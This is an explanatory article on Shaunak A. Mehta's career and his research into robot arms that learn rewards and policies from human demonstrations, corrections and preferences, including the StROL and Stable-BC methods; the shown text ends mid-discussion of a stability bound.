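# Shaunak A. Mehta and his research on robots that learn from people

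## Education, doctoral work and career to 2026

Shaunak A. Mehta studies how robot arms can learn tasks from people. A person might guide the arm through a task, push it when it goes wrong, rank two of its attempts, or sketch a path on a photograph of the workspace. Much of his work deals with human input that is wrong, sparse or tiring to give. He earned his doctorate in mechanical engineering at Virginia Tech in 2025 and then joined Fujitsu.

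### From Jodhpur to Virginia Tech

Mehta studied mechanical engineering, with a minor in robotics and mobility systems, at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur and graduated in 2021. On his website he names Suril V. Shah as his supervisor there. His undergraduate research, from July 2019 to May 2021, was mostly on visual servoing, or steering a robot by camera. The controller compares where features appear in the current image with where they should appear, then moves the arm to reduce the difference. In 2020 Mehta, Shah and three co-authors wrote a preprint on modelling the image with a mixture of Student's t-distributions. These have heavier tails than the normal distribution, so a few stray points distort the fit less.

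The problem is harder when the object is tumbling and does nothing to help the robot, as with a broken satellite. In the approach Mehta describes in his résumé, feature points on the object trace an ellipse in the camera image as it turns, and the controller uses the error between the current ellipse and the desired one. He ran this on a six-jointed UR5 arm and intended it for repairs in orbit. In spring 2021 he did vision-based motion planning for a half-humanoid robot from the Indian Space Research Organisation.

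As a student, Mehta interned at the furniture maker Godrej Interio in 2018, where he designed a rail-guided vehicle for moving materials between plants. In 2019 he interned at IIT Patna under Atul Thakur, where he worked on a device that lets trainee surgeons feel forces from virtual organs.

In August 2021 Mehta moved to Virginia Tech as a graduate research assistant in Dylan Losey's Collaborative Robotics Lab (Collab), which develops learning and control algorithms for robots that work with people. Personal and assistive robots are among the main applications. In *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans*, Losey argues that most research in this area concentrates on the learning algorithm and gives too little thought to the person teaching the robot. People provide small amounts of data, often worse than the behavior they have in mind, and a good algorithm has to be designed with those limits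 in mind from the start.

Losey sorts the lab's research into three themes. "Learning as control" treats the learner as a dynamical system whose state changes with human input, so researchers can use stability theory to show where it will settle. "Learning as representation" covers compact codes that help a person and a robot interact, such as a mapping that lets someone drive a many-jointed arm with a simple joystick. "Learning as communication" covers methods for showing the teacher what the robot has and has not yet learned. Mehta's first paper in the lab, written with Sagar Parekh and Losey in 2022, was about joystick mappings. Most of his later work falls under "learning as control".

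### A cup, a laptop and four basic terms

In an example from Mehta's dissertation, a robot arm has to carry a cup to a goal with a laptop near its path. Some people want the arm to go straight to the goal, while others want it never to pass above the laptop. The robot does not know in advance which its user prefers.

A **reward function** scores states or trajectories by how well they match what the person wants. A trajectory is the sequence of states the robot passes through during the task. In an invented example, a path loses one point for every 10 centimeters of travel and, if the owner is cautious, five points for every second above the laptop. A straight path of 60 centimeters that spends one second above the laptop scores −11, while an 80-centimeter detour that avoids the laptop scores −8, so the detour is better. For an owner who doesn't care about the laptop, the same paths score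 −6 and −8, so the straight path is better.

**Regret** measures how far the robot falls short:

$$\text{regret} = R(\xi^*) - R(\xi)$$

Here $R$ is the reward function, $\xi^*$ is the ideal trajectory and $\xi$ is the one the robot took. If the detour is the best path available to the cautious owner, a robot that goes straight has a regret of 3. For the relaxed owner, a robot that takes the detour has a regret of 2. Lower regret is better, and zero means the robot did as well as possible. Computing regret requires knowing the true reward, which is easy in a laboratory, where the researchers set the task, but much harder in a stranger's kitchen, so the regret figures from Mehta's experiments are evidence about assigned tasks.

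A **policy** is a rule that maps what the robot observes to the action it takes. In Losey's notation it is

$$u_R = \pi_\theta(x)$$

where $x$ is the state (where the cup, the laptop and the arm are), $u_R$ is the robot's next action, and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the rule, usually the weights of a neural network.

**Imitation learning** is the general name for learning a task from human examples and feedback. The cup's owner could give a demonstration by guiding the arm all the way around the laptop. They could also give a correction by shoving the arm aside when it drifts over the keyboard, or watch two runs and state a preference for one. A preference takes the person almost no effort but provides very little information compared with a demonstration, which contains a whole route.

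The robot can use such data in two ways. It can infer the reward function and then search for a trajectory that scores well. Or it can learn the policy directly, and the simplest way to do that is behavior cloning, which trains the policy to copy the expert's action in each recorded state. Losey writes the cloning objective as

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{(x,u)\in D} \lVert u - \pi_\theta(x)\rVert^2$$

so that training reduces the squared gap between the demonstrated action $u$ and the policy's own choice, summed over the dataset $D$. Nothing in this sum refers to states outside $D$. If the laptop sits somewhere new, a small value of $L$ is no promise that the cup will miss it. A learned reward can at least score paths that nobody demonstrated, though it can score them wrongly, and the robot still has to search for a good one. Mehta has worked on both routes.

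### Honda, the dissertation and Fujitsu

From January to May 2024, Mehta interned at Honda Research Institute in San Jose, California. He worked with Rana Soltani Zarrin on multi-fingered robot hands, and they published a study of how much of a long task such a hand could complete using a mix of learning and control methods. He received a master's degree from Virginia Tech in December 2024.

Mehta earned his doctorate in 2025. His dissertation, *Robot See, Robot Do*, is dated 3 September on its title page and 18 September in the library's record. Losey chaired the committee, whose other members were Michael D. Bartlett, Kaveh Akbari Hamed and Andrea Bajcsy. Mehta's résumé lists robotics as the field of both graduate degrees, but the doctorate is formally in mechanical engineering.

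Mehta's thesis, *Robot See, Robot Do* (2025), organizes his research by the kind of teaching available to the robot. If a person is present and gives good feedback, the robot can learn one reward function from demonstrations, corrections and preferences together. If the feedback is noisy or biased, StROL changes the learning rule so that the robot learns the right task from a wider range of inputs. Stable-BC, a form of behavior cloning, is for cases where the robot has only the demonstrations already collected. The last part concerns the teacher's time and covers *L2D2* (Mehta, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2025), which replaces most physical demonstrations with drawings on a tablet. The thesis does not include the gripper research or the Honda study.

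Collab's *People* page lists Mehta as a lab member from 2021 to 2025 and Fujitsu as his next employer. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on safety tests for language models that have been given a personality, lists his affiliation more specifically as Fujitsu Research of America. Neither source includes his job title.

His other 2026 paper, *IndoorR2X*, is closer to his earlier field, though no person teaches the robots in it. It presents a simulator and benchmark in which a large language model plans for a team of robots, using data from the robots and from fixed cameras and other sensors in the building. The researchers ran three simulated robots on household tasks in 85 virtual scenes. Robots that shared a map did much better than robots working alone. Adding the building's sensors left the success rate about the same but cut the distance traveled by roughly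 another 11%.

In tests of sensor failure, the success rate stayed at 92% when the researchers removed every object detection from the cameras, though the robots traveled farther to look for things. When the sensors gave false reports, for example that a device was off when it was on, success fell steadily as the errors grew. A planner can send a robot to look for missing information, but it may skip a necessary step if the information it has is false. These results come mainly from simulation. The physical trial, with two mobile robots, two web cameras and three rooms, served to illustrate the idea.

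### Rigid fingers with soft adhesives

Alongside the learning research, Mehta helped build a gripper with Bartlett's Soft Materials and Structures Lab at Virginia Tech to help people with disabilities eat. Losey and Bartlett, in *Unifying Rigid and Soft Grippers for Assistive Eating*, write that more than one million American adults with physical disabilities need help to eat. A robot arm with rigid fingers can pinch a heavy object but struggles with small or slippery food. Soft grippers have the opposite weakness. To combine their strengths, Mehta, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *RISO*, mounted switchable soft adhesives on rigid fingers. The robot can make the adhesive hold an item and then release it. The gripper can pinch with the fingers, stick with the adhesive, or do both at once.

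A larger team drawn from both labs developed the design further. In *Combining and Decoupling Rigid and Soft Grippers to Enhance Robotic Manipulation*, Keely, Kim and colleagues (2024) modeled how the adhesives behave, then mounted sheets of them on the fingers and wrote control strategies for robots and human operators. Their grippers handled objects from 2 milligrams to 2.9 kilograms, but that range doesn't show how likely any particular grasp is to hold, which matters when a robot is feeding someone. Keely and colleagues also reported that the grippers could pick up, carry and release a larger set of objects than existing ones, and that participants preferred them. Mehta describes his own contribution as a framework for assisted grasping with the gripper.

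### Papers and co-authors

The table covers Mehta's papers up to the end of his doctorate. Other researchers share his name, but his ORCID, a unique author identifier, is listed on the index page *Shaunak A. Mehta* as 0000-0002-3160-6879. Several of the papers circulated as preprints before appearing in journals, including the 2024 grippers paper in *Soft Robotics* and the drawing paper in *Autonomous Robots*. The drawing paper is dated 1 September 2025 in *Publications*, the list kept by co-author Heramb Nemlekar's lab, Collaborative & Autonomous Robotics Research.

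| Year | Paper | Co-authors | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Student Mixture Model Based Visual Servoing | Mithun P, Shah, Bhatnagar, Krishna | Preprint |
| 2022 | Learning Latent Actions without Human Demonstrations | Parekh, Losey | International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA) |
| 2023 | Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences | Losey | ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction |
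| 2023 | RISO | Kim, Hoegerman, Bartlett, Losey | International Conference on Soft Robotics (RoboSoft) |
| 2024 | SARI | Jonnavittula, Losey | ACM Transactions on Human-Robot Interaction |
| 2024 | StROL | Meng, Bajcsy, Losey | IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters |
| 2024 | Waypoint-Based Reinforcement Learning | Habibian, Losey | International Conference on Intelligent Robots and Systems (IROS) |
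| 2024 | Mixed-method dexterous manipulation (Honda) | Soltani Zarrin | International Conference on Humanoid Robots (Humanoids) |
| 2024 (preprint) | Combining and Decoupling Rigid and Soft Grippers | Keely, Kim, Hoegerman, Ramirez Sanchez, Paul, Mills, Losey, Bartlett | Soft Robotics |
| 2025 | Stable-BC | Ciftci, Ramachandran, Bansal, Losey | IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters |
| 2025 | L2D2 | Nemlekar, Sumant, Losey | Autonomous Robots |

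Losey co-authored all nine papers from the Virginia Tech years other than the Honda study, and he treats learning as a control problem throughout his account of the whole lab. Bartlett's group supplied the expertise in soft materials. Yeunhee Kim, from that group, and Joshua Hoegerman, a master's student of Losey's, worked on both gripper papers. Bajcsy co-authored StROL before she sat on the dissertation committee. Forrest Meng, then an undergraduate in the lab, also co-authored it.

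Several co-authors were fellow doctoral students. Ananth Jonnavittula led SARI, which is about repeated use of shared autonomy, where the robot helps a person steer it. Soheil Habibian worked with Mehta on waypoints. Parekh started in the lab the same year as Mehta and has since followed him to Fujitsu. Nemlekar came as a postdoctoral researcher in 2024, after several years of work on how a robot can apply what it learned about a worker's preferences in one assembly task to another. He now runs his own lab at California State University, Northridge.

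The 2023 article on demonstrations, corrections and preferences is the only one of the Virginia Tech papers that Mehta and Losey wrote without other co-authors. It became the first research chapter of Mehta's dissertation.

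## Learning one reward from demonstrations, corrections and preferences, 2021–2023

Two of Mehta's early papers at Virginia Tech were about steering a robot arm. Earlier systems learned from a caregiver's demonstrations how to turn joystick inputs into arm movements. *Learning Latent Actions without Human Demonstrations* (Mehta, Parekh and Losey, 2021) removed the need for those demonstrations. A simulated arm practiced changing the state of nearby objects in as many ways as possible, and a neural network then compressed its motions into "latent actions", one or two numbers that a joystick can set. Ten participants finished a table-clearing and pouring task faster this way than with standard joystick control, but their ratings were inconclusive. The arm had also learned to push objects off the table.

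Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey (2022), in *SARI*, had the arm learn from its user's habits. When the current joystick inputs resemble earlier ones, the robot takes over part of the motion. Otherwise, it leaves control with the person. Once the robot had learned from six repetitions of opening a drawer, participants needed the joystick for significantly less of the task than they did without help. To train the part that detects unfamiliar behavior, the researchers bent recorded motions at random, an easy way to produce unfamiliar examples. Mehta's next paper also uses randomly bent motions, but as examples of what the person chose not to do.

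### Comparing a person's input with nearby alternatives

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, wanted people to be able to teach an arm a new task with any mixture of the three kinds of feedback. Existing methods could combine them, or some of them, but at a price. Many wrote the reward function as a weighted sum of features:

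$$r_\theta(s) = \theta \cdot \phi(s)$$

A feature is a measurement that might matter to the task, such as the cup's height above the table. A programmer supplies the list of features $\phi$, and the robot only has to infer the weights $\theta$. This problem is fairly small, and Bayes' rule works well for it. But a robot without a laptop feature cannot represent its owner's wish to avoid laptops, however often the owner pushes it away from one.

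Other methods learned the reward with a neural network, without using the list. They then relied on reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries many motions and gradually favors those that score well. This takes time and may be dangerous when a person is within reach of the arm.

Mehta and Losey assume that a person's input is better, by that person's own standards, than small variations on it. For example, someone who guides a cup around a laptop could have taken a slightly different route but didn't. The robot can therefore generate those other routes and treat them as worse examples, without asking the person for more input.

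To make an alternative, the method adds smooth noise to the recorded trajectory $\xi$:

$$\hat{\xi} = \xi + M\lambda, \qquad M = (A^{T}A)^{-1}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a list of random numbers, one for each timestep. The matrix $A$ computes accelerations along the path, and multiplying by $M$ spreads each random number over the neighboring timesteps. As a result, the altered path $\hat{\xi}$ bulges gently away from the original. Unsmoothed noise would make the path jitter, and the network could then learn to penalize only jitter.

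A neural network then gives every state a score $r_\theta(s)$, where $\theta$ now stands for the weights of the network. The score of a trajectory, $R_\theta(\xi)$, is the sum over its states. The network's scores imply a probability that the person's version is the better one:

$$P(\xi \succ \hat{\xi}) = \frac{\exp R_\theta(\xi)}{\exp R_\theta(\xi) + \exp R_\theta(\hat{\xi})}$$

Training reduces the loss $-\log P$, which depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the person's path scores 0.6 higher than the alternative, $P$ is about 0.65 and the loss is 0.44. With a gap of 2, $P$ rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If the network instead scores the alternative one point higher, $P$ is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31, so a badly ordered pair changes the weights much more than one the network already orders correctly.

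All three kinds of feedback go through this formula, with different things on the losing side:

- The method compares a demonstration with altered copies of itself.
- It compares a correction with the piece of the robot's motion that the person replaced, and also with altered copies of the correction.
- It compares a preferred trajectory only with the trajectory the person ranked below it. Choosing the better of two bad attempts does not make the winner good, so here the method generates no alternatives.

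The total loss is the sum of the three parts:

$$L(\theta) = L_D(\theta) + L_C(\theta) + L_Q(\theta)$$

Designers can give one kind of feedback more weight by generating more comparisons from it. Mehta and Losey weighted the three equally.

One of the two comparisons for a correction is safer to assume than the other. If somebody takes the trouble to push the arm, the new motion is very probably better than the old one. It is less obvious that the new motion is also better than every small variation on it, since a person pushing a moving arm is unlikely to find the best path.

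### Choosing questions and computing a path

The method trains three of these networks on the same feedback and averages their scores. Each starts from different random weights, so they tend to agree where the feedback is informative and drift apart where it isn't. The robot can use that disagreement to decide what to ask. It shows the person two trajectories and asks which is better, choosing the pair whose answer should provide the most information about the reward:

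$$I = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\sum_{\theta} P_i(\theta)\,\log_2\frac{m\,P_i(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}P_i(\theta')}$$

Here $m$ is the number of networks, $i$ runs over the two possible answers, and $P_i(\theta)$ is the probability of answer $i$ according to the network with weights $\theta$. Suppose two networks predict a 0.95 probability that the person will prefer path A, and the third predicts 0.05. The expected information gain is then about 0.65 bits, because either answer will be strong evidence against at least one network. If all three networks predict 0.95, the expected gain is zero. It is also zero if all three predict 0.5, even though the robot is as uncertain as possible about the answer, because neither answer would favor one network over another. The formula therefore avoids pairs that are too alike to tell apart. Asking is optional, and the robot can also learn from rankings that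 people volunteer.

Mehta and Losey use constrained optimization, rather than trial and error, to turn the learned reward into a motion. A numerical solver searches for the trajectory with the highest total reward, given a fixed starting point and, if the person has marked one, a fixed goal. The arm moves only after the solver has finished. The person can then correct or rank the result, the networks retrain on that feedback, and the solver runs again.

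### Tests with six inputs

The first simulation paired a simulated seven-jointed Franka arm with 15 simulated people, each of whom taught it to carry coffee close to a table and to keep it from passing over a laptop. Every method received six inputs. With two demonstrations, two corrections and two preferences, the unified method had significantly lower regret than any version of itself limited to one or two kinds of feedback. It also beat three methods that, like it, started without features:

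- behavior cloning, in a form that lets the person step in and correct the robot;
- adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from demonstrations and keeps comparing the behavior that reward produces with the human's;
- a method that learns from demonstrations and preferences, originally developed for Atari games.

The simulation found no significant difference between the unified method and RRIC, a Bayesian method that had all the relevant features from the start.

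The unified method's advantage depended on which types of feedback it received. With only demonstrations, it did worse than behavior cloning. Among the versions given only some types of feedback, those with corrections alone or with demonstrations and corrections did best. Mehta and Losey attributed this to the simulated teacher giving all the demonstrations at once but making each correction after seeing what the robot had learned so far. Some of the benefit of using multiple types of feedback may therefore come from teaching in rounds.

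The user study had 15 participants in three groups of five. One group taught the arm to carry a cup close to the table, another to keep its distance from the user, and the third to scoop with a cup and pour. Each participant taught their group's task with all four methods, in varying order, and started afresh each time.

| Method | Six inputs per participant | Tasks on which the unified method had significantly lower regret | Did participants significantly prefer the unified method for future use? |
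|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 6 demonstrations | Keeping distance | No |
| AIRL | 6 demonstrations | All three | Yes |
| Atari method | 2 demonstrations, 4 preferences | All three | Yes |
| Unified method | 2 demonstrations, 2 corrections, 2 preferences | – | – |

The unified method had lower average regret than behavior cloning, the simplest baseline, on all three tasks, but with five people per task, only one of those differences was statistically significant. Participants rated the unified method as a better learner than every baseline.

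The methods also received different kinds of feedback, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the loss function. Participants could have corrected the robot under behavior cloning and AIRL, but after two demonstrations its motion was still so far off that they preferred to demonstrate the whole task again. Teaching took about 10 minutes with the unified method or behavior cloning and more than 15 with the other two. Participants' preferences split the methods into the same two pairs, and Mehta and Losey acknowledge that teaching time may have influenced those preferences.

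Ratings for ease of giving feedback and for flexibility did not differ significantly between methods. This is awkward for a project motivated by the idea that people should be free to teach however suits them, but the study didn't really test that freedom because it fixed the number of each kind of input in advance.

### Known and missing features

Two further experiments with simulated people on real robot arms tested when it is better to learn without a list of features. One compared the unified method with Coactive, which assumes its list is complete, and Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), which can learn a missing feature from extra demonstrations made for that purpose. Each method received one demonstration of the task and 19 corrections.

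When the robot had every relevant feature, the older methods did as well as the unified method or better. All three performed about equally at moving close to the table. FERL had lower regret at avoiding the laptop, and both older methods did better at carrying a cup upright. The unified method could also use the features, but it had to learn from the feedback how they related to the reward, while the older methods assumed the reward was a weighted sum of them.

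The researchers then removed the feature that described how the arm should move, leaving only the distance to the goal. The unified method now had significantly lower regret than both FERL and Coactive on the laptop and cup tasks. On the table task it beat FERL, but its difference from Coactive was not significant. With no features at all, it beat both on every task. FERL did worse even though the simulated teacher gave it ten extra demonstrations for each missing feature, on top of the 20 inputs.

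The other experiment compared the unified method with DemPref, a Bayesian method that learns from a demonstration and then asks for preferences. It used 500 simulated people, whose rewards depended on the distance to a bowl, the distance to a ball and the height above the table. The unified method was given none of these features. DemPref did better than the unified method when it was given all three, but worse when one was missing. In that case, its performance also declined as the person answered more questions, because it had to treat every answer as evidence about the two features it had, including answers that were really about the third.

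In the same experiment, the unified method learned significantly more from ten questions chosen by the information formula than from ten random ones. Both sets of questions were better than the demonstration alone.

The choice between the two approaches therefore depends on how well a designer can predict the task. On a production line, the designer can list the relevant measurements in advance, and a short list makes good use of scarce feedback. In a home, the list will eventually be incomplete. The experiments do not show how a robot could determine which situation it is in.

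Mehta and Losey also state two limitations. The method does not guarantee that the learned motion will be safe around people, and designers who add constraints on speed or workspace to the optimization have to know what those constraints should be. Without such constraints, the three losses do not prevent the arm from swinging towards somebody.

The other limit is that the method assumes human input is "noisily optimal", meaning that people make mistakes but are right on average. Someone who can't reach the far side of a table will stop short in every demonstration, and more demonstrations will only repeat the error. The same person could still rank two trajectories that do reach the far side. Mehta and Losey suggested using one kind of feedback to detect bias in another, but did not build this. Mehta returned to biased input in StROL.

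### Learning from mixed feedback since 2025

Later research has used more kinds of feedback and examined more closely what each kind means. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) covers six kinds, all simulated. Besides demonstrations, corrections and comparisons, these include numerical ratings and also descriptions, with which a person judges a set of features rather than a single trajectory.

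The moment at which a person steps in to correct a robot holds information that the unified method ignores. Wang (2026), working with Tesca Fitzgerald at Yale, used both this timing and the correction itself in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, a study of 876 corrections by 120 people. If somebody watches for several seconds and then grabs the arm, they probably thought its behavior was getting worse, so the learner treats each moment before the intervention as better than the next. Like Mehta and Losey's method, it also treats the corrected motion as better than the motion the robot had planned, but it drops the stronger of the two assumptions in their correction loss, that the correction is optimal.

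Comparisons from before the intervention were best for predicting when a person would step in, while comparisons from after it were especially good for inferring the goal. A model that used both did well at each task, including with people it had not been trained on. Wang also compared neural networks with weighted sums of the same features. The networks inferred the goal far more accurately, which supports Mehta and Losey's choice of model. Comparing the corrected and planned motions moment by moment worked much better than comparing one overall score for each, which counts against the use of overall scores in Mehta and Losey's unified loss. These results are evidence about inference only, because the Yale researchers have not yet used the learned values to control a robot.

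A push on the arm can also be ambiguous. Moving the arm away from a laptop may also take it further from the table's edge, lengthen its path and change its posture, and a network could raise the score for any of these changes. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, cite both the unified method and StROL among approaches that learn only from moving the robot. In their own method, the robot's path stays fixed while the person rearranges the scene until the path becomes acceptable, so only the moved object can explain the change.

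In one test, the robot had to avoid a laptop but could ignore the cup beside it. None of the models that Ngui and colleagues trained on arm movements learned which object to avoid. A model trained instead on edits in which the laptop moved learned something close to the right answer. The researchers made all the edits themselves, so it is still unknown how other people would choose between moving the robot and moving the objects.

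The largest change is in scale. Mehta and Losey trained three small networks from scratch for each person and task. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained one general reward model on more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, starting from a network that processes video and text. The structure is similar to Mehta and Losey's. The loss is a sum of three parts, one of which compares pairs of trajectories, and the training process creates some of the worse examples by running part of a successful video backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work. In robot-learning experiments, policies that used Robometer succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those using the best alternative.

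Robometer can score an unfamiliar task without new feedback from a person, which removes much of the teaching that the unified method was meant to make easier. However, it scores progress towards a written instruction. If the instruction is to bring the coffee and doesn't mention the laptop, the owner still has to convey their wish about the laptop in some other way.

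## Keeping robot learning stable when human data are flawed or scarce, 2023–2025

A person who wants a robot arm to keep a cup away from a pitcher may push the arm too hard. If the robot treats the push as exactly what the person wants, it moves too far, the person pushes it back, and this back-and-forth may never settle. The unified method handles persistent errors of this kind poorly because it assumes that people are right on average. In *StROL* (Stabilized and Robust Online Learning), Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023) changed the learning rule to tolerate a wider range of mistakes. "Online" means that the robot updates its estimate while the person is still correcting it.

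### When a push improves the estimate

The robot keeps a single best guess, $\theta$, of the reward weights. Each push changes it:

$$\theta_{\text{next}} = \theta + \alpha\, g$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the step size, and $g$ is the change that the push suggests. A common rule compares the state the push produces, $x_H$, with the state the robot would have reached alone, $x_R$:

$$g = \nabla_\theta\big(R(x_H,\theta) - R(x_R,\theta)\big)$$

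If the reward is a weighted sum of features, $g$ is the difference between the features of the two states. A push that moves the cup further from the pitcher raises the weight on that distance, and a harder push raises it more.

Mehta and colleagues treat the estimate as a moving system that should come to rest at $\theta^*$, the weights the person has in mind. The remaining error is $e = \theta^* - \theta$. One update turns it into $e - \alpha g$, whose squared length is

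$$\lVert e - \alpha g\rVert^2 = \lVert e\rVert^2 - 2\alpha(e\cdot g) + \alpha^2\lVert g\rVert^2$$

The error therefore shrinks whenever

$$\alpha^2\lVert g\rVert^2 - 2\alpha(e\cdot g) < 0$$

This is a Lyapunov argument, a standard tool of control theory. The analyst picks a quantity that is zero only at the goal, here the squared error, and finds the conditions under which it falls at every step.

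Suppose there is one weight, the robot starts at $\theta = 0$, the person wants 1, and $\alpha = 0.5$. A push with $g = 1$ moves the estimate to 0.5 and halves the error. The left side of the condition is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. A push with $g = 5$ moves the estimate to 2.5, so the error grows to 1.5, and the left side is 6.25 − 5 = 1.25. Any $g$ between 0 and 4 reduces the error, and $g = 2$ brings it to zero.

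The paper calls the set of helpful human pushes the basin of attraction. In most of control theory, that term instead means the set of starting points from which a system settles at its goal.

The condition covers only one update. To reach $\theta^*$, the robot needs a series of helpful pushes whose benefits don't shrink too quickly. For example, if the error goes from 1 to 0.75 to 0.625, with each reduction half the size of the last, the error keeps shrinking but never falls below 0.5.

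### Training the learning rule in advance

A working robot cannot check the condition, because it would need to know $\theta^*$. Mehta and colleagues do the checking beforehand, with simulated people. The designer supplies a prior, which states how likely different wishes are, and a model of human error. The prior might have two peaks, one for people who want the arm to avoid the pitcher and one for people who don't care. The training program draws a wish from the prior, works out the push that would teach it best, and adds random noise to that push. A neural network $\hat g$ then learns to adjust the original rule:

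$$\tilde g = g + \hat g$$

The paper's correction term, $\hat g$, is a change to the learning rule, not a correction that a person makes to the arm.

Training minimizes the left side of the stability condition, with $\tilde g$ in place of $g$, summed over the simulated pushes. That expression equals $\lVert e - \alpha\tilde g\rVert^2 - \lVert e\rVert^2$, and the network cannot affect the second term. Training therefore fits each step to the whole remaining error, as if the robot should reach the right answer in one move. If people with different wishes might have given the same push, the best fit is an average of the steps they would need, weighted by each wish's probability under the prior. StROL's tolerance for bad pushes comes largely from this use of the prior.

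The adjustment can be no larger than the original update. In the example above, the network could cut the update from 5 to 2 and hit the target. If the person pushed in the wrong direction, the network could at most cancel the update.

### Tests with simulated drivers and real people

In one simulation, a robot car on a two-lane highway had to work out whether the driver behind it wanted to pass or stay back. It met 250 simulated drivers. In another, 100 simulated people taught an arm either to reach for a plate and avoid a cup or to do the opposite, with corrections over the first five timesteps. Mehta and colleagues compared StROL with four alternatives:

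- the original gradient rule;
- One, which updates only the weight that best fits the push;
- MOF, which ignores pushes that don't fit any of the weights;
- a network that learned the whole rule from scratch.

When the simulated people behaved as they had in training, StROL had significantly lower error on the highway and lower regret on the arm. With noise and bias both raised to 50%, it still had lower regret on the arm, but its error on the highway no longer differed significantly from that of three of the four alternatives. When people's wishes did not follow the expected prior, StROL only matched the existing rules. The network trained from scratch did relatively well on the highway but not on the arm, where the right update depends on the robot's position as well as the push. The designer's original rule was a useful starting point for this harder problem.

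In the user study, 12 participants physically corrected a Franka arm as it carried a cup across a table with a plate and a pitcher on it. Each participant taught three tasks with StROL, One and MOF, after watching the robot perform the ideal motion. In two tasks, the robot had to bring the cup to the plate while keeping it low over the table and away from the pitcher, and one of these also required the right cup orientation. The third task, which the prior did not include, was to move away from every object with the cup upright.

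Averaged over the tasks, participants spent significantly less time correcting the robot when it used StROL, and its regret was significantly lower. They also rated StROL as more intuitive and a better learner. With the other two methods, some people corrected the arm for a long time without success, and others gave up after a few pushes.

These results show that a good prior helps when robots learn from real people, whose errors don't exactly match the simulated noise. They are weaker evidence that StROL can learn tasks outside its prior. Two of the three tasks were in that prior, while the baselines had all the relevant features but no training on the likely tasks. The statistical tests pooled all three tasks, so they don't show how StROL performed on the unexpected one alone.

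A strong adjustment can also do harm. If $\hat g$ overrides the original rule, the robot may keep returning to the tasks it expects, and a person who wants something unusual can't teach it. If $\hat g$ is too weak, StROL makes little difference. Mehta and colleagues advise a small adjustment when the designer has no reliable prior. They also suggest that a robot could estimate how skilled its teacher is and set the strength accordingly, though they did not build this.

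A better learning rule also cannot always resolve the ambiguity that Ngui and colleagues describe in a person's push. If the prior makes avoiding the laptop and avoiding the cup beside it equally likely, a push away from both objects gives StROL no basis for choosing between the two.

### Small errors that grow

StROL needs a person beside the robot, while Stable-BC works from recorded demonstrations alone. Losey presents the two as the same idea at different levels, with StROL reducing the error in what the robot has learned and Stable-BC the error in where the robot is.

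Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues (2024) use air hockey as their main example in *Stable-BC*. A person shows a robot arm how to hit a puck, and the arm learns by behavior cloning. When the puck later arrives at an angle that was not in the demonstrations, the policy picks a slightly wrong action, which takes the arm further from the demonstrated states, where its next action is worse. The underlying problem is covariate shift, a difference between the situations a robot was trained on and those it meets when acting. Most remedies collect or synthesize more data, but Stable-BC uses the existing data and shapes the policy so that the robot moves back towards states the person demonstrated.

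A robot that moves along a line, with its velocity as its action, shows why cloning aland can fail. Its only demonstration is a speed of 1 at position 0. The policies $\pi(x) = 1 - 2x$ and $\pi(x) = 1 + 2x$ both reproduce that action, so both have a cloning loss of zero. If two robots following the same policy start 1 centimeter apart, the gap between them shrinks to 0.14 centimeters in one second under the first policy and grows to 7.4 centimeters under the second. The policy's slope determines whether the gap shrinks or grows, but the cloning loss at that single state doesn't depend on the slope.

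For a real robot, let $x$ be the robot's state and $y$ the environment's, such as the position of the puck. If $(x', y')$ is the current situation and $(x, y)$ a demonstrated one, then for small differences

$$\dot z = A z, \qquad z = \begin{bmatrix} x' - x \\ y' - y \end{bmatrix}$$

The matrix $A$ combines the slopes of the policy with the physics of the robot and its surroundings. Its eigenvalues determine whether errors grow or shrink, as the slope did on the line. Along the direction for each eigenvalue $\sigma$, an error changes over time like $e^{\sigma t}$. If the real part of $\sigma$ is negative, the error dies away, while an imaginary part only makes it oscillate. When every real part is negative, the robot moves back towards the demonstrated behavior.

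Stable-BC adds a penalty for positive real parts to the cloning loss:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y,u)\in D}\Big[\lVert u - \pi_\theta(x,y)\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i \max\big(0,\ \mathrm{Re}\,\sigma_i\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of stability. On the line, a slope of +2 would add a penalty of $2\lambda$, and a slope of −2 would add none. The cloning term is still necessary because a perfectly stable robot might come to rest near a demonstrated state and never finish the task.

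The guarantee is narrower than the paper's phrase "provably robust" suggests. It applies only close to the demonstrations, where the linear approximation holds. The penalty is also zero when an eigenvalue's real part is exactly zero, where errors persist instead of shrinking. And because $A$ changes as the robot moves, negative eigenvalues at each point do not, in general, guarantee that errors shrink over the whole path.

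### When the environment is unknown

To compute all of $A$, the robot needs a model of how its surroundings move. An air hockey robot has no such model for the puck, so it can compute only the part of $A$ that governs its own error:

$$\dot e_x = A_1 e_x + A_2 e_y$$

Here $e_x$ and $e_y$ are the errors in the robot and the environment. $A_1$ describes how the robot's error feeds back on itself, and $A_2$ describes how strongly the robot responds to a change in the environment. For this case, Stable-BC penalizes both positive real parts in the eigenvalues of $A_1$ and the size of $A_2$. The result is weaker because the robot's error may not disappear, but the error should stay limited as long as the environment differs from the demonstrations by at most $\varepsilon$.

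The bound printed in the paper does not establish this:

$$\lVert e_x(t)\rVert \le \frac{\lVert A_2\rVert\,\varepsilon}{\lVert A_1\rVert}\big(e^{\lVert A_1\rVert t} - 1\big)$$

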